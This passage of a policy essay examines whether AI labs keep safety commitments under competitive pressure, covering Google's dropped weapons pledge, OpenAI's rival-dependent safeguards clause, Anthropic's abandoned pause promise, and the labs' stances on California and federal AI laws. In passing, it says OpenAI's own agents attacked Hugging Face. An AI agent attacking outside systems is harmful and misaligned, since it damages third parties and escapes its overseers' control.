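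Google's rivals were keen to take its place on Maven. Other technology giants had originally wanted the contract too, according to The Intercept (2019). *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that had grown out of Maven. Google had fallen behind in one market, though nothing suggests that this slowed its AI research.

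### How the pledge ended

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google also cited a "complex geopolitical landscape", according to Weatherbed. These reasons concern competition between countries, but Google's commercial rivals had also moved towards military work. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta and Anthropic both made their models available to American defence agencies.

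Politics had also changed. Google withdrew the pledge weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted.

Employees had meanwhile lost much of their leverage. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that after Maven the company closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise.

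The events of April 2026 support her view. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the deal. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had lost its military business by refusing them.

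Google didn't match the surveillance limits OpenAI had added to its contract a month earlier. Google's agreement states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that this wording gives no contractual guarantee, and that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so this comparison may make its limits look stronger than they are.

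Google kept the pledge for six years and eight months, even though Amazon and Microsoft never adopted the same restriction. If Google couldn't sustain a restriction those rivals didn't share, it should have dropped the pledge much sooner. The restriction put Google at a greater disadvantage once other AI labs started selling to the Pentagon, but by then the employees who had demanded the pledge were also much less able to defend it. In terms of the rule *d* > *c* + *r*, Google had less to lose by refusing its staff and more to lose competitively by keeping the pledge. The case fits the leverage view, which expects a concession to last as long as the pressure does, at least as well as it fits the competitive view.

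### OpenAI's clause about other developers

Google never said in 2018 that its pledge depended on what other companies did, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since written such conditions into their frontier safety frameworks.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. The version of April 2025 allows the release of a model with "High" capability if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. In a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds that another developer might release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if it:

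- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares evidence of this.

Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, and Lab A releases a capable model with no safeguards. All 100 can use A's model, so Lab B's safeguards stop almost nobody, and B can truthfully say that removing them adds little to the danger. Once B has removed them, A can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would do little good, because the 100 people would switch to B's model. Each lab's reasoning is sound, but it leaves both models without safeguards.

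OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this by requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival that triggered the change. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still comply. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the first condition, the most important one.

Fortune (2025) reported early objections to the clause, with a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, made the more basic objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about models with "Critical" capabilities, the level above High.

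OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 1 September 2026 its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing version. The company had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new practices for training, and it does not appear to have published a full replacement by early December.

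OpenAI also does not appear to have used the clause about rivals. With Astra, it instead slowed its own work while competitors carried on. OpenAI wanted the freedom the clause gives it, but has not needed it so far.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's change went further. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

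| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | "Not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Company plans that do not depend on rivals, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, after public notice | Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone |
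| When it must delay | Whenever its safeguards are inadequate | When it has a significant lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Reporting | Assessments of its models' capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer stops to make its models safe while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

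Anthropic describes its old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overstates the change, since the version in force in 2025 already had an exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected rivals to force it to choose between the promise and its competitive position, a situation it admits "has not yet arisen".

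An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which could require a delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as ones that could produce, in one year, two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain the risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose it is four months ahead, needs six months to build adequate safeguards, and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. It would wait three months and then go ahead with half the work unfinished.

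If instead all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the case that seems most likely, in which several labs are close together and one of them is careless. In the third situation, a rival has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a cost similar to the rival's. Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This puts the race to the top in writing, but only for improvements that meet that cost condition.

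Anthropic wrote these terms itself, and they are almost exactly what the competitive view predicts. But a lab sincerely concerned about safety would also refuse to fall behind if it believed its presence at the frontier made the world safer.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the revision as a question of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its word. One promise it abandoned was not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments but later argued inside the company for the change, replied that the specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

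Karnofsky may be right that a rigid rule written in 2023 was a poor fit for the risks of 2026. But recruits, customers and legislators had relied on the old promise, and it protected them only if Anthropic would keep it when it became inconvenient. Anthropic says the public goals in its new safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", so it can miss one without breaking a promise.

The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a high risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, its board and the independent trust that appoints directors must approve the risk report. An outside reviewer must examine a report on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These checks are new, but they don't stop a training run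 unless someone decides to use them.

Anthropic made four minor revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between April and July, and the July edition still includes the appendix on competitors. The company's delay in November therefore went beyond anything its policy clearly required.

In the same week of February that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic seems willing to be the only lab to lose a customer over such limits, but it no longer promises to pause, which could have meant losing its place at the frontier.

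### Would the labs rather have a law?

Anthropic's policy recommends regulating every frontier developer at once as a solution to the collective action problem. If competitive disadvantage were the only obstacle to concessions, labs should welcome such laws, or at least not fight them.

The first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill covered any such company doing business in California, so none of the leading American labs could have escaped it by moving out of the state. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway. Anthropic objected to the first version, obtained amendments that weakened it, and then said its benefits probably outweighed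 its costs. Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the labs supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

A year later Newsom signed a much milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 18 minutes of Anthropic's sales in April 2026. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Because breaking a promise in a framework is illegal but withdrawing one is not, labs have a reason to remove promises they might not keep.

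| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | Blocking state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then mildly favourable | Signed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | In favour |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | No public endorsement | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Called it a positive step after it passed | In favour |
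| xAI | Musk in favour | Signed the safety chapter only | No clear position | No clear position |

Signing the EU's code of practice is limited evidence that concessions last. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. For most labs, signing made it easier to obey a law they could no longer stop. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices met both the code and California's law, but OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

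The last column covers federal preemption, in which Congress stops states from making their own rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block most state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. OpenAI and its allies reasonably objected that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable, but that doesn't explain why they would accept having no rules at all. A company worried mainly about rivals would have asked Congress to make the strictest workable state law national.

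### Money for and against regulation

The labs and their leaders have also spent heavily on politics. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, much of it unrelated to AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. They spent more on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws and for a single national framework. Meta put $65 million into its own political funds, mainly for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

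Brockman's gifts were personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI wanted. But much of this money went to fighting rules that would have applied to every large developer.

### Mandatory testing

The labs' proposals became more demanding in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal and another on job losses.

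Amodei says Anthropic was cautious earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 how best to test for the dangers, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. The company therefore supported transparency laws first, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. This explanation is consistent with its complaints about SB 1047, though a company that simply disliked the bill would say the same. In his second essay on pacing, in November, Amodei went beyond testing and asked for a law with embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

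OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though it started further away. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes that governments require frontier developers to secure their systems and that public institutions evaluate models before release. It also proposes "harmonized" transparency rules, which could mean either a national minimum or a national limit. States could add to a minimum, as Amodei wants, but could not go beyond a limit. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models.

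Anthropic's record fits the competitive explanation best. It stopped promising to pause even if its rivals did not, and it has asked for laws that would make them pause too. These laws would bind Anthropic early, because a power to block dangerous models would apply first to the lab with the most capable model. Critics who suspect regulatory capture point out that the laws might also burden smaller competitors more.

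OpenAI's record has fit this pattern only since 2026. Before that, it opposed one uniform law, tried to replace another and asked for relief from the rest. It may have changed its mind after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. A less generous explanation, in line with the forestalling view, is that it shifted because some law had begun to look likely.

Google and Meta fit this explanation poorly. Both opposed SB 1047, favoured blocking state laws and signed the White House accord in September, which Basu described as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures. Meta has a partial defence, because a uniform law can still affect companies unequally. It was giving away the weights of its main models in 2024, and a developer can't shut down copies that other people are running. This defence does not apply to Google, whose opposition is easier to explain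 by the direct burdens of regulation, such as lawsuits, audits and the loss of freedom to decide when a model is ready. Google would face these even if every rival did too.

xAI is the least consistent. Musk backed SB 1047 when his company was still well behind the leaders, and so had the least to lose from a law that might slow them. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law applies to its rivals as well, but xAI argued that the summaries would expose its trade secrets. A lab with unusual data gives away more than its competitors when all of them have to disclose, so even a rule that treats every company identically can leave one of them worse off.
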